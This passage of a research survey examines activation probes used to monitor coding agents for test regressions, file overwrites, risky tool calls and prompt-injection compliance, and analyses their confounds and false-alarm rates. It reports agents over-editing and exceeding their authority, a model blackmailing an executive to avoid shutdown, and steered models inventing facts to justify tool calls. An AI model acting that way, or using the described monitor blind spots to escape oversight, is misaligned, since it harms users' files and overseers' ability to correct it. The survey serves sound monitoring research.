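Silva and colleagues compare their probes with guessing. A predictor that assumes nothing will change, like the one Jin and Rinard used for the robot, would be a more demanding baseline. The most direct test would be limited to cases where the label changes, such as runs in which all old tests still pass but the next edit will break one. If a probe could identify those runs before the edit, the activations would contain information about the coming failure.

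### From a score to an alarm

An AUROC of 0.75, the regression score for Laguna on Pro, means that the probe ranks a version with a broken test above a sound one three times out of four. That is far better than chance, but it makes a poor alarm. Suppose 100 of 1,000 saved versions contain a regression, and the probe's scores for the two groups form bell curves of equal width. The possible thresholds would then include these:

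| Regressions caught, of 100 | Sound versions flagged, of 900 |
|---|---|
| 24 | 45 |
| 50 | about 150 |
| 90 | about 570 |

An approver would have to block most of the harmless edits to catch nearly all the regressions. With a stricter threshold for flagging edits, most regressions would get through.

The harness can also run the tests, which shows directly whether any are broken. A weak probe could still help decide which edits to test first when the test suite is slow, or add some evidence where tests are missing. Using it to stop an agent would require much better accuracy. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs under a limited budget and found that stopping runs that seemed likely to fail helped only when the monitor's AUROC within a task reached about 0.84 to 0.93.

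### Changing the correctness signal

Silva and colleagues do not claim that the agents use the information their probes detect. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tahimic and Cheng (2025) did intervene, although on single functions and on correctness rather than regressions. They used Gemma-2-2b, a small model that solved about 30 percent of a set of simple Python problems. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, in the hope that each direction represents one recognizable feature. Tahimic and Cheng searched the dictionary for directions that were more active before correct programs than before incorrect ones, or the reverse.

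The researchers recommend one direction in the activations as an error alarm because its F1 score is 0.821. F1 combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of errors caught. But about 70 percent of the programs were wrong, so an alarm that went off every time would also score 0.82. The direction's AUROC was only about 0.6.

Their interventions are more informative. When they pushed the activations along a direction associated with correct code, 4.04 percent of the wrong programs became correct. In one case, a function meant to count characters had returned zero for each of them, and after the push it counted them properly. However, the same push broke 14.66 percent of the correct programs. If 30 percent of 1,000 programs passed before the push, it would repair about 28 programs and break about 44.

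They then edited the model's weights so that no layer could write this direction into the residual stream. This broke 83.6 percent of the correct programs, compared with 19.0 percent when they removed an unrelated direction. So the model does use the direction, but perhaps more as a signal to start writing code than as a judgment that the code is correct. Without it, the model often wrote only comments or nothing at all, and the direction mainly promotes spaces, tabs and comment marks.

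*A Heckler in the Hidden State* (Miglani, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) found a similar imbalance in six diffusion models, which write code by repeatedly filling in partly hidden text. Linear probes could distinguish passing attempts from failing ones. Pushing the activations along a probe's direction did not reliably improve the code, but pushing them the opposite way made it worse. Damage alone is weak evidence that a model uses a signal for a particular purpose.

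A signal can also control a model's answer without being accurate. Campos and colleagues asked models whether a program was correct, then copied a small part of the activations for one program into those for another. At some layers of gpt-oss-20b, this produced the intended yes or no in 91 to 95 percent of cases. Yet on programming languages it had not been trained on, a probe on the same part of the activations barely predicted whether the model's verdict was right (AUROC 0.52 to 0.58). Conversely, the parts of a model that best predict a property may not produce it. *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (2026) reports that the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that best predict insecure code hardly overlap with those that produce it.

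Researchers could push an agent's activations along the probe's direction right after a harmless edit, before the agent has seen any test output. If the agent then reran the tests or undid the edit more often than after a push of the same size in a random direction, that would be evidence that the regression signal influences what the agent does next.

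## Detecting a file overwrite before the command is written

A broken test is hard to predict because it can be several steps removed from the edit that caused it. In September 2026, Sarfati at Goodfire tried a simpler case, testing whether a model's activations just before it writes a shell command show that the command will change an existing file.

The model was GLM-5.3-Flash, which uses 18 billion of its 320 billion parameters for each token. TechNode reports that its developer, Zhipu, has published the weights, so outsiders can read its activations. Goodfire has a commercial interest in showing that activations are informative, because it offers a platform for understanding and debugging models (*Build AI models the way you write software*). However, Sarfati explains in detail why the first version of the experiment was misleading.

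### Two prompts and a file comparison

In every run, the model had a copy of a real software project, a bug report from SWE-bench Verified and up to 40 tool calls. With the edit prompt, its task was to find the relevant code and change it to fix the bug. With the investigate prompt, its task was only to write a diagnosis in a new file called `INVESTIGATION.md`, and the prompt included the sentence "You must not modify or delete any existing file in the repository".

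The harness labeled each call by comparing the project's files with the starting snapshot. A call counted as an overwrite if it changed or removed a file in that snapshot. Creating new files did not count, and neither did later changes to files the agent had created. Unlike the regression label in the study by Silva and colleagues, each label applies to a single command.

### A probe that detected the choice of tool

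In the first 300 runs, the model had a shell and a separate editing tool, which replaces one exact piece of text in a file with another. It made 7,433 calls, 579 of which were overwrites. Sarfati held 273 calls out of training, and a linear probe predicted the overwrites among them with an AUROC of 0.981.

But 561 of the 579 overwrites went through the editing tool, while almost all the harmless calls used the shell. A score based only on which tool the model was about to use reached 0.959. For a yes-or-no cue like this one, AUROC has a simple form:

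```
AUROC = 0.5 + (a − b) / 2
```

Here a is the share of overwrites with the cue, and b is the share of harmless calls with it. If 97 percent of overwrites and 5 percent of harmless calls used the editing tool, a probe could reach an AUROC of 0.96 by detecting only the tool, without any information about files.

Only 18 overwrites went through the shell, too few to establish whether the probe detects overwrites or just the choice of tool. The probe separated them from 530 harmless shell calls with an AUROC of 0.968, but the direction that distinguishes the two tools scored 0.919 on the same calls. Removing that direction's contribution lowered the probe's AUROC to 0.875. Removing all of it may be too strict, though, because the editing tool has only one purpose, so a direction that detects the tool may partly detect an intention to edit.

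In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) found the same kind of problem in probes meant to detect whether a model recognizes a test. Researchers usually train these probes on benchmark questions and ordinary chat messages, which differ in format as well as purpose. When Devbunova rewrote ordinary requests in benchmark formats, such as multiple choice, a standard probe classified 94.5 percent of them as tests. A probe trained on tests and ordinary requests in both formats made this mistake only 7.2 percent of the time. Breaking the link between the cue and the label in the data is safer than trying to subtract the cue afterwards. Sarfati's second experiment broke that link by removing the editing tool.

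### Matching commands by mechanism

In the second experiment, the model could change files only through the shell. It completed 200 runs with the edit prompt and 100 with the investigate prompt, across 12 projects. It made 7,914 shell calls, and 546 of them were overwrites. Sarfati sorted the commands by mechanism:

| Mechanism | Overwrites | All calls of this kind | Share that overwrote a file |
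|---|---|---|---|
| Python script | 496 | 3,864 | 12.8% |
| `sed -i` (edits a file in place) | 28 | 104 | 26.9% |
| git commands such as `checkout` and `stash` | 15 | 39 | 38.5% |
| Text appended from the shell | 5 | 19 | 26.3% |
| `cp` or `mv` | 2 | 5 | 40.0% |

A command's mechanism only weakly predicts whether it will overwrite a file, since seven out of eight Python scripts changed no existing file. To remove this cue, Sarfati paired each overwrite with a harmless command that used the same mechanism and came from a different run, at a similar step and with a similar prompt length. Sarfati found a match for 544 of the 546 overwrites, then trained the probe on eight of the projects and tested it on the other four, which supplied 175 pairs.

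The probe uses the activations at the token that opens the tool call, before the model has written the tool's name or any of the command. Cross-validation on the training projects selected layer 35, which is more than three quarters of the way through the model's 45 attention layers (Raschka, *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*).

On the four test projects, the probe's AUROC was 0.986, with a 95 percent interval of 0.974 to 0.996. It scored the overwrite above its partner in 97.7 percent of pairs. The lowest AUROC for any project was 0.971, on the mathematics library SymPy. The AUROC was 0.990 on Python scripts alone and 0.939 on the 42 other commands.

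The controls did much worse at ranking the same calls:

| What produced the score | AUROC for overwrites |
|---|---|
| Overwrite probe | 0.986 |
| Overwrite probe after removing the signal for Python commands | 0.976 |
| Probe trained only to recognize Python commands | 0.655 |
| Step, prompt length and whether the model wrote reasoning | 0.576 |
| Probes trained on shuffled activations, average of ten | 0.460 |

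Two of the ten probes trained on shuffled activations reached 0.626 and 0.645 by luck, so the 0.655 for recognizing Python commands may be little better than chance. The gap between these controls and the overwrite probe is much too large to be luck.

Sarfati also applied the first experiment's probe, unchanged, to the new pairs. It scored 0.940, although the new runs had no editing tool to detect, so it had evidently learned something about overwriting. The first experiment could not show this because tool choice explained nearly the same result.

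The matching does not control for intention, though. In a typical pair, one script might patch a source file and the other might reproduce the bug, and only the agent writing the first script meant to edit a file.

### Comparing activations with written reasoning

Even at the model's highest reasoning effort, its reasoning block was empty before 50.3 percent of the shell calls and 58.4 percent of the overwrites, so a monitor that reads the reasoning would have had no text to check in those cases. The probe still scored 0.978 on the 194 test calls with no reasoning.

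On the 156 test calls that had some reasoning, Sarfati compared the probe with four ways of reading the text, none of which had access to the command.

| Reader | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe on the activations | 0.994 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 as a judge | 0.893 |
| Classifier trained on word counts | 0.893 |
| Keyword list with trained weights | 0.786 |
| Fixed keyword list | 0.635 |

The keyword lists did poorly because the model's notes describe how the code should behave and seldom mention changing a file. The word "update" appeared before 25 percent of the overwrites in the test projects and before 5.4 percent of the harmless calls. Seven of the 16 patterns on the fixed list never appeared in the test projects.

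At a threshold that flagged 1.1 percent of the harmless calls, the probe caught 96.9 percent of the overwrites and the judge caught 9.4 percent. This comparison is uncertain because only 92 of the 156 calls were harmless, so 1.1 percent is a single call. The difference in AUROC, 0.101 with an interval of 0.057 to 0.160, is better supported.

The comparison is also uneven because the judge received only a one-paragraph description of the setting and the reasoning from one turn, while the model's activations draw on the whole session, including the bug report and every earlier command. A judge with the full transcript would probably do better, especially when the model announces an edit in one turn and carries it out in the next. For the same reason, the score of 0.978 without reasoning does not rule out written clues in the session.

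A classifier that read the finished command scored 0.966 on all 350 test calls, though it had only 738 training commands to learn from. Sarfati did not test a strong language model that read the command itself. For approving commands, such a model would be the natural alternative to reading activations, because the harness can always pause between writing a command and running it. Reading the activations a moment earlier saves little time and is mainly useful as evidence of what the model had computed before it wrote the command.

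### How early the signal appears

When the model does reason, the signal becomes strong only near the end of its reasoning. Sarfati trained a separate probe on the token before the one that opens the tool call and applied it to earlier tokens in the reasoning. Its AUROC was 0.962 one token before the call opened, 0.919 four tokens before, and 0.771 sixteen tokens before. The score tends to rise in the last few words of the reasoning, when the model settles on an action, as in "I'll just edit the files manually with sed."

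Other studies report a similar effect of reasoning. *Why2Speak* (2026) examined how a model decides whether to intervene in a task. When the model reasoned first, a probe predicted the decision poorly at the start of the reasoning (0.664) but well at the end (0.976). When the same model answered without reasoning, a probe could predict the decision immediately (0.997). *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) found that unnecessary tool calls were much easier to predict at the end of a model's reasoning than at the end of the prompt.

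The pattern is not universal. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could predict tool calls by two small reasoning models before either model had written any reasoning, with an AUROC above 0.9 on both benchmarks. This prediction was easier because many of the requests plainly had no suitable tool. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) also reads the activations before the model starts to write, with the aim of catching leaks of secrets.

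Esakkiraja and colleagues also changed the signal and observed the effect, a step Sarfati does not report. They averaged the activations before decisions to use a tool, subtracted the average for decisions not to, and added the difference to the model's activations as it ran. In one example, a user asked to hear the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. The unmodified model replied that it could not play music. With the difference added, the model generated reasoning in favor of using the tool and set the volume to 100.

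At the strongest settings, pushes toward or away from a tool call reversed 11 to 79 percent of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and which way the push went. Pushes along a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none. This is good evidence that the models used the signal, or something close to it, when choosing whether to call a tool.

Researchers could run an equivalent test for overwriting by steering GLM-5.3-Flash along the layer-35 direction during an investigate run and checking whether it starts to edit existing files. Without such a test, we can't tell much from Sarfati's result about whether the model relies on the signal.

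### An edit that failed and then succeeded

The agent whose patch failed because of a stray `cd /` was working on a documentation tool called Sphinx. The user had reported that Sphinx listed the same source location several times in its translation files. By its sixteenth call, the agent had found the fix that the project's developers had published. It wrote that it would apply the same changes, and then checked the relevant lines. The heart of the fix removes duplicates by turning a list into a set:

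```
before:  positions = [(source, line) for ...]
after:   positions = sorted(set((source, line) for ...))
```

Call 17 was the attempt that crashed, and the agent wrote no reasoning before it. Before call 18, the agent noted its mistake and decided to rerun the patch, which then worked. Call 17 therefore counts as harmless and call 18 as an overwrite. Just before call 18, the probe's score was 3.63, above the alarm threshold of 0.84 (as probabilities, 0.97 and 0.70). The judge gave the same call only 20 out of 100, because the agent had written about rerunning something without mentioning an edit. Seeing call 17 would have made it clear what the agent was about to rerun.

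Sarfati did not score call 17 with the probe, so this example cannot show how the probe responds to a failed edit. A high score there would not have been much of a mistake anyway, because the model had not yet written `cd /` when the tool call opened, so the best available prediction was probably that the files would change.

A second reading at the end of the command, before the harness ran it, would be more informative because the text would then include the stray `cd /`. If the score fell after those characters but stayed high for the correct version, the activations would contain information about the command's effect as well as the agent's aim.

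### Misses and false alarms

Sarfati set the alarm threshold to catch 90 percent of overwrites in the training projects. In the test projects, the alarm caught 166 of 177 overwrites (93.8 percent) and flagged 5 of the 175 matched harmless calls (2.9 percent).

Most of the 11 misses were commands that changed files indirectly. In one, the agent put `git stash` inside a test run. The command sets aside uncommitted edits and restores the files to their last committed version, which lets a programmer check whether a test fails without the new code. Another ran a code generator that rewrites project files. A third ran a script the agent had written to a temporary folder several turns earlier. All 11 fell into the Python category because Sarfati classified each command by the first pattern it matched.

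Most of the false alarms occurred when an agent tried to edit a file and failed. In some cases, the text it tried to replace was not in the file. In others, it wrote a patch script and never ran it. One command in SymPy was supposed to correct two lines of a test file but changed nothing. The probe scored it at 4.59, higher than the successful Sphinx patch.

These errors support Sarfati's conclusion that the probe detects the intention to edit an existing file. The score was often high when an agent intended an edit that did not happen, and often low when a file changed without a direct edit. By the three tests for a representation, the signal is readable but not specific to the effect.

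This conclusion is based on only 16 errors, and some of the other examples fit it less well. Two failed edits in SymPy scored 0.17 and 0.16, below the threshold and far below the successful edits that Sarfati lists. The model may have been less committed to changing a file immediately, or its activations may have reflected some doubt about the result. To find out, a researcher could collect several hundred attempted edits and test whether the probe gives higher scores to those that succeed. All of these attempts would share the intention to change a file, so any difference in scores would have to come from something else.

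The probe's output also often differs from the labels when an agent edits its own files. If an agent creates a test script and later corrects it, the file comparison labels the correction harmless because the file did not exist at the start. The probe flagged 24 of 40 such edits. It seems to have learned to detect edits to any file that exists at the time of the edit, regardless of who created it.

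In one run, the agent used `sed -i` to correct a small script in a temporary folder outside the project, and the probe scored the command at −2.45. This is only one case, but it suggests that the probe may respond more to edits within the project than to file edits in general.

An approver might not care if an agent rewrites its own scratch file, but the probe does not reliably distinguish scratch files from a user's files, and that distinction is what matters in many accidental deletions.

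### Edits that the user had asked for

The investigate prompt was meant to provide a setting in which any overwrite would be unwanted, but the model changed no existing files in the 2,864 calls it made under this prompt in the first experiment or the 2,110 in the second. Every overwrite that Sarfati used to train or test the probe therefore came from a run in which the user had asked for changes to the code.

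Some of those changes went beyond the request. The Sphinx patch altered the source file with the bug, a test file and `CHANGES`, the project's changelog. The user had asked for the source changes needed to resolve the issue, which does not clearly include the test file or `CHANGES`. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) found that additions of this kind are common. On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developers had, and most of the extra edits were to tests. For program code alone, the ratio was 0.86.

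However, extra tests are a poor substitute for incidental effects because the agent writes them deliberately. The probe also gives a single score to a command that makes both the requested edit and the extra tests. Its score of 3.63 for the Sphinx patch applies to the whole command and doesn't show that the command would touch three files instead of one.

The labels also leave out the most common incidental effects. Running a project's tests often creates caches and logs, but the comparison does not count these because they are new files. The counted effects closest to incidental ones are indirect overwrites, such as when a code generator rewrites files. The probe missed several of these, as would be expected if it detects intention.

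Other experiments have produced many more unrequested changes, partly by giving less explicit instructions. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) found that Claude Code never exceeded its authority when the prompt stated what it was allowed to do, but exceeded it in 17.1 percent of the same scenarios without that statement. Sarfati's investigate prompt was similarly explicit, which may be why the model always obeyed it.

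In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took the beginning of a real coding session and had a language model continue it as the user. In one version, the simulated user asked only questions, such as why a piece of code was slow or how to deploy a project. Some agents treated the questions as instructions and went beyond reading files. Kimi K3 did this about twice as often as the next model. In the file-management tasks of *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, agents modified unrelated files in up to 21.5 percent of cases.

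Sessions like these could provide the overwrites that Sarfati's data lacked. If an agent misreads a question as a request and decides to fix the code, a probe that detects intention should still flag the overwrite. It would be less likely to flag overwrites that occur when the agent runs a formatting tool on one file and the tool rewrites forty others. Testing both cases would show whether the activations contain any information about changes the agent did not intend.

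### How many alarms would be right

The share of alarms that are right, called precision, depends on how common overwrites are. If π is the share of calls that are overwrites, T the share of overwrites that the probe catches and F the share of other calls that it flags, then:

```
precision = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)
```

In the second experiment, overwrites made up 546 of 7,914 calls, or 6.9 percent. With the reported rates of 93.8 and 2.9 percent, about 71 percent of alarms would be right. If only 0.1 percent of calls were overwrites, about 3 percent would be. For 10,000 calls, the numbers are:

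| | Overwrites are 6.9% of calls | Overwrites are 0.1% of calls |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrites | 690 | 10 |
| Overwrites caught | 647 | 9 |
| Other calls | 9,310 | 9,990 |
| False alarms | 270 | 290 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 71% | 3% |

The lower rate is realistic for an agent that is supposed to leave existing files alone. GLM-5.3-Flash made 4,974 calls under the investigate prompt without overwriting a file. If the calls were independent and the true overwrite rate were above 0.06 percent, the chance of seeing at least one overwrite would have been at least 95 percent.

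*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes the same calculation for programs that detect computer break-ins. In its example, a network produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from break-ins. For two thirds of its alarms to be right, even a detector that catches every break-in can flag only about one in 100,000 of the harmless records. Axelsson also cites research on industrial control rooms, which suggests that most operators would stop trusting an alarm by the time half its alerts were false.

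If 0.1 percent of calls are overwrites, half of the probe's alarms would be right only if it flagged no more than about 0.09 percent of other calls. That is roughly a thirtieth of the false-alarm rate Sarfati measured. Showing that a probe met this standard would take about 3,200 harmless calls with no false alarms, and Sarfati's matched set had 175.

The 95 percent interval for the 2.9 percent figure runs from 1.2 to 6.5 percent, and that uncertainty alone would put the precision in Sarfati's data between 52 and 85 percent. The rate may also be different for ordinary traffic, because the matched calls are deliberately similar to overwrites. Sarfati found somewhat lower rates in two other groups, with 2 false alarms among 79 harmless calls from other parts of the edit runs and 10 among 600 investigate calls. But an agent that often revises its own scripts could trigger many more false alarms.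 If such edits made up 5 percent of its calls and the probe flagged 60 percent of them, they would add 3 percentage points to the false-alarm rate.

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, measured how much the choice of harmless cases can matter. One of their detectors had an AUROC of 0.879. With attacks in 2 percent of sessions, 11.7 percent of its alarms were right when all the other sessions were ordinary, but only 3.9 percent were right when all the other sessions were designed to be hard to distinguish from attacks.

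False alarms also add up over a session. The investigate runs in the second experiment averaged about 21 calls, and the agent did nothing wrong in any of these runs. At the rate of 10 in 600, about three in ten of them would set off at least one false alarm, if false alarms are independent.

Sarfati recommends using the probe as a first screen, with a threshold based on harmless traffic from the deployment itself. The probe would be paired with an exact safeguard, such as a snapshot of the files or a write-protected copy of the project. For an investigation, write protection would be enough to keep the project's files intact, and the probe would add only an early sign that the agent was about to try something it had been told not to do. When the user wants the code changed, write protection is not an option, but nearly every correct alarm would be for an edit the user had requested, because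 Sarfati's labels do not separate requested edits from unwanted ones.

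## Probes for risky actions and insecure code

Sarfati's overwrite probe can predict that an agent is about to edit an existing file, but not how much the edit matters. Replacing a stale cache and replacing a company's only customer list are both overwrites. A person approving the agent's actions needs a warning that reflects the consequences. Several researchers have trained probes to detect risk, harm or insecure code, but the labels often come from things that are easier to record than consequences, such as the name of a tool or the wording of a request.

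### The Tool-Risk probe

In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) of Barclays trained a probe to predict whether an agent's next tool call would be low, medium or high risk. They used two open-weight models, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B, and multi-step agent sessions from NVIDIA's Nemotron dataset. The probe used activations averaged over the last 32 tokens before each action, so it had no access to the call itself.

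Before the probe reads these activations, a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Tahimic and Cheng used, turns the activations h into a much longer list of features z, from which it can approximately rebuild h:

```
z = φ(W h + b)
h ≈ D z + c
```

The function φ sets most of the features to zero, and training adjusts W, b, D and c to keep the rebuilt vector accurate. In a hypothetical example, the network might approximate h as 3.1 times a "passwords" feature plus 0.8 times a "file paths" feature. A language model usually names each feature from the texts that activate it most strongly, so the names are summaries and can be wrong.

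The advantage for an auditor is that a warning comes with a list of active features instead of one unexplained score. It costs some accuracy. Probes on the raw activations were right 94.0 percent of the time for GPT-OSS and 96.3 percent for Gemma, while the Tool-Risk probe had these results:

| | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on Nemotron | 90.3% | 88.5% |
| Accuracy of always answering "low" | 88.8% | 86.7% |
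| High-risk calls identified | 49 of 69 | 61 of 89 |
| Agreement with labels on a second benchmark | 46.6% | 43.7% |

Overall accuracy is not very informative here because nearly nine in ten calls were low risk, so always answering "low" would score well without finding any high-risk calls. The probe found about 70 percent of the high-risk calls.

### Risk tiers from tool names

The labels come from keyword groups that assign every tool to one tier. Of the 968 tools, 920 are low risk, mostly searches and lookups. Another 27 are medium, including `write_file`, and 21 are high, including `sendemail`, `deleteaccount` and `exec`, which runs a command. A tool's tier is the same whatever the call does, as these invented calls illustrate:

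| Call | Tier | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| `exec("ls")` | high | nothing |
| `exec("rm -rf src")` | high | deletes the source code |
| `write_file("notes.txt")`, no such file yet | medium | adds a file |
| `write_file("accounts.csv")`, only copy | medium | destroys the accounts |

A probe could therefore succeed by detecting which type of tool the model is about to use and learning each type's tier, without any information about consequences. The user's request may be enough to identify the type, since a request to reset a password will probably lead to the use of a password tool.

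Tatsat and Shater argue that the probe picks up cues about consequences, because its strongest features concern passwords, logins and accounts, not just tool names. But the high tier contains `modifypassword`, `forgotpassword` and `getusertoken`, so features about passwords could identify many of its tools by name alone.

The second benchmark, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, supports the simpler explanation. In one trading session, the probe on GPT-OSS rated all five steps high risk. Placing an order belonged in that tier, but two other steps only looked up an order and checked an account. The probe seems to have responded more to the trading context than to the next action. Some of the disagreement may instead come from the labels, since the researchers had to fit a new set of tools into the old tiers.

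They also removed features to see which ones mattered, but only for a companion probe that predicts whether the model needs a tool. Removing ten features changed that probe's prediction in 4 of 10 cases for GPT-OSS. The model did not generate anything new, so this test shows which features the probe uses but not which ones the model uses.

To test for consequences, researchers would have to compare calls to the same tool that do different amounts of damage. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) makes a similar comparison between harmful chat requests and harmless ones that look alike, and concludes that probes can detect risk but not judge context.

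### Identical calls with different documentation

*Agent Safety From Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) studies guard models, which read a conversation or an agent's session and label it safe or unsafe. It uses pairs of sessions in which every message and the final tool call match byte for byte. The only difference is that in the unsafe version, the description of the called tool lacks some information.

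The guards' own answers ranked these pairs no better than chance, but a direction in their activations ranked up to 94 percent of pairs correctly, and up to 98 percent in general-purpose models. When the researchers made the same change to the description of a tool that the agent never called, accuracy fell to near chance. The type of tool therefore cannot explain the signal, which depends on how the call relates to the tool's documentation.

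This is good evidence that activations can carry context that a model's answer omits. But deleting a sentence from a tool's description does not change what the tool does, so the two calls would have the same effects. The label records whether the agent had grounds for the call, not how much damage the call would cause.

The researchers also found that this direction was nearly at right angles to one for openly harmful content, so a detector for harmful language may miss an unsafe use of a tool. They then trained a general probe on six sets of agent sessions. With Qwen3-4B, its average F1 score was 80.7 when training included examples from every set. On sets left out of training, it averaged 62.6, compared with 61.1 for the best guard model.

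### Harmless words with a dangerous result

Instructions to a kitchen robot are a clearer example of how wording can hide a consequence. "Ignite the curtain" sounds dangerous, while "place a metal fork in the microwave" is dangerous but contains no alarming word. In *When Words Are Safe but Actions Kill*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models represent these two kinds of danger separately.

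The researchers first used 600 household instructions, half of them unsafe. On Qwen2.5-3B, a probe trained on openly dangerous instructions detected 89.4 percent of other openly dangerous instructions but only 19.8 percent of those with a hidden physical danger. The directions for the two kinds of danger were 76 degrees apart, compared with an average of 60 degrees when they split the unsafe instructions at random.

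However, the unsafe instructions were sorted into the two groups using a list of 25 keywords, so the groups were bound to differ in vocabulary. A random division would not reproduce that difference. The angle could reflect words such as "break" and "drop" as much as a difference between two kinds of danger.

A second test dealt with this problem. Wang and colleagues combined 48 objects with 38 places and labeled each pair by whether the combination was dangerous. Every object and every place appears in both safe and unsafe pairs. A fork is dangerous in a microwave but not in a drawer, for instance, and plenty of other things can safely go in a microwave. No single word gives the answer away. For comparison, the researchers also trained probes on labels that had the same balance but no basis in physics. The AUROCs were:

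| Test cases | Word counts | Probe | Probe on labels without physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that also appear in training | 0.497 | 0.905 | 0.735 |
| Pairs held out of training | 0.254 | 0.718 | 0.398 |

The 0.735 shows how much a probe can gain by memorizing pairs, so the second row is the one that matters. The balancing causes the scores below 0.5 in that row. If the fork is dangerous in half of its places and the test holds out a dangerous one, most of the remaining examples with forks are safe, so a method that relies on single words will tend to label the held-out example safe. The appropriate baseline is therefore 0.398, and the probe clearly beats it. However, the researchers chose the layer using results from the whole dataset, which may have raised the probe's score somewhat.

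Of the studies in this section, this one comes closest to showing that activations reflect an action's consequence as well as its kind. The model read these instructions and did not plan the actions itself, but the design would carry over to shell commands. For example, deleting a temporary copy of a private key is harmless, but uploading it is not. The reverse is true for the only copy of a public documentation file. A probe that ranked new combinations like these correctly could not rely on the command or the file alone.

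### Zenity's detectors for misbehavior

Recognizing danger in a text is different from predicting what a model will do. *Agents can do destructive actions unprompted*, a post by Zenity Labs, reports tests of three prediction methods. Zenity sells security products for AI agents, and it also published the work as a paper at Agents in the Wild, a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML. The post opens with the PocketOS deletion, but the experiments mainly used advice questions and a blackmail scenario instead of shell commands.

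In the first experiment, the researchers compared a normal model with a version deliberately trained to misbehave. They gave both the same prompts and took the difference between their activations as a "misalignment" direction. This direction separated the two models perfectly, even on prompts not used to compute it. But it gave no signal when the researchers forced the normal model to begin a harmful answer, or before the normal model misbehaved under pressure in an agent task. The direction had captured which model was running, which stayed the same when the normal model behaved badly.

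In the second experiment, which used only one model, the researchers wrote the opening of a harmful answer to a medical, legal or security question, then let the model continue. The model returned to safe advice about 76 percent of the time. A probe applied at the end of the supplied text predicted whether this would happen, with an AUROC of 0.80. It was right about 5 percentage points more often than always making the same guess would be.

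The same activations predicted the topic of the question with an AUROC of 0.999, and Zenity Labs concludes that the probe was relying on topic. That figure alone does not prove it, since activations can contain information that the probe doesn't use. The stronger evidence is that probes trained on one topic failed on another in five of six combinations. A probe trained on medical advice would therefore work poorly on legal advice, and there is even less reason to expect it to work on file deletions.

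Zenity recommends building and testing detectors on sessions from the specific agent they will monitor. Zenity sells such services and so has a commercial interest in this advice, but the results support it.

### Exposure to an attack and compliance with it

Failures like Zenity's may depend on which cases researchers compare during training. Sinha (2026), in *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, studied prompt injection in AgentDojo, a simulated office where some emails and files contain an attacker's instructions. In the main experiment, the agent made an unsafe tool call in 141 attacked cases and resisted in 99. Another 40 cases contained no attack.

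A probe trained to separate the 141 unsafe cases from all the others mostly learned to detect the attack. It perfectly distinguished attacked cases from clean ones, even when the agent had resisted, but was poor at predicting, before the action, which attacked agents would comply (AUROC 0.67). Retraining the same type of probe on attacked cases alone raised the AUROC to 0.76, and a stronger type trained on those cases reached 0.85.

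Sinha suggests that this could explain some negative results, including those in a paper by Fomin and colleagues whose figures closely match Zenity's. In that paper, a direction that scored perfectly on its original comparison flagged none of the 342 cases where the researchers had supplied the start of a response and the model then acted unsafely. Sinha did not rerun those experiments, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

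A classifier that used only the words in the agent's context also scored 0.85. When no user task appeared in both training and test data, the probe scored 0.80 and the text classifier 0.78. An approver with access to the log would therefore gain little from the activations here, but the activations could help when part of the text is missing.

### Steering toward blackmail and toward tool calls

Zenity's third experiment tested a proposed cause of misbehavior. The researchers extracted directions for emotions such as desperation and calm from short stories. They placed the model in a scenario where an email assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The desperation signal rose as the scenario escalated.

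To check whether the signal predicted blackmail, the researchers wrote two versions of the scenario that were identical for the first 12,704 tokens and then diverged. The activations were the same up to that point, as they must be for identical text, so the signal could not have predicted how the versions would differ. This check doesn't show whether the signal after that point carries any information about the model's response.

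The researchers then added the desperation direction to the activations, and the blackmail rate rose from about 5 percent to about 20 percent. But a random direction of the same size raised it to about 17 percent, and directions for cats, weather, sports and geography raised it too. Most of the effect apparently came from disturbing the model. Zenity Labs says only the unrelated concepts could reveal this, but its random direction had already produced most of the increase.

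In the steering test by Esakkiraja and colleagues, by contrast, the unrelated direction reversed no tool decisions, but they tried only one, so their control was narrower than Zenity's. Blackmail in an emotionally charged story may also be easier to trigger by accident than a well-formed tool call that the model had decided against. Still, the effect they found grew with the strength of the steering. On one benchmark, adding 4, 8 and 12 times the direction made Qwen3-4B call a tool in 16, 38 and 62 percent of the cases where it had originally declined. When the model answered without reasoning first, the figures were 14, 18 and 29 percent.

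Reasoning made the model easier to steer, and the written reasoning often supported the decision it was steered toward. Two language models acting as judges agreed on how to classify 58 of the reversed decisions described above. In 53 of them, the model had invented facts, default values or user wishes to justify the call.

Pushing the model in the other direction led it to make excuses for not acting. When a user asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, the unmodified model searched for one. After the push, the model reasoned at length about whether it needed to specify the state, then asked the user for more information. An approver who read only this reasoning would see a plausible concern about a missing detail and no sign that the push was the cause.

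### Reviewing code with a second model

Reading or steering a model's activations requires access to its weights, and many teams use coding agents whose developers do not release them. In *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, a paper for an ICML workshop on AI governance, Wiryadi (2026) proposes that these teams have an open-weight model review the agent's code and apply a probe to the reviewer's activations. This works with any agent, because the reviewer needs only the finished code.

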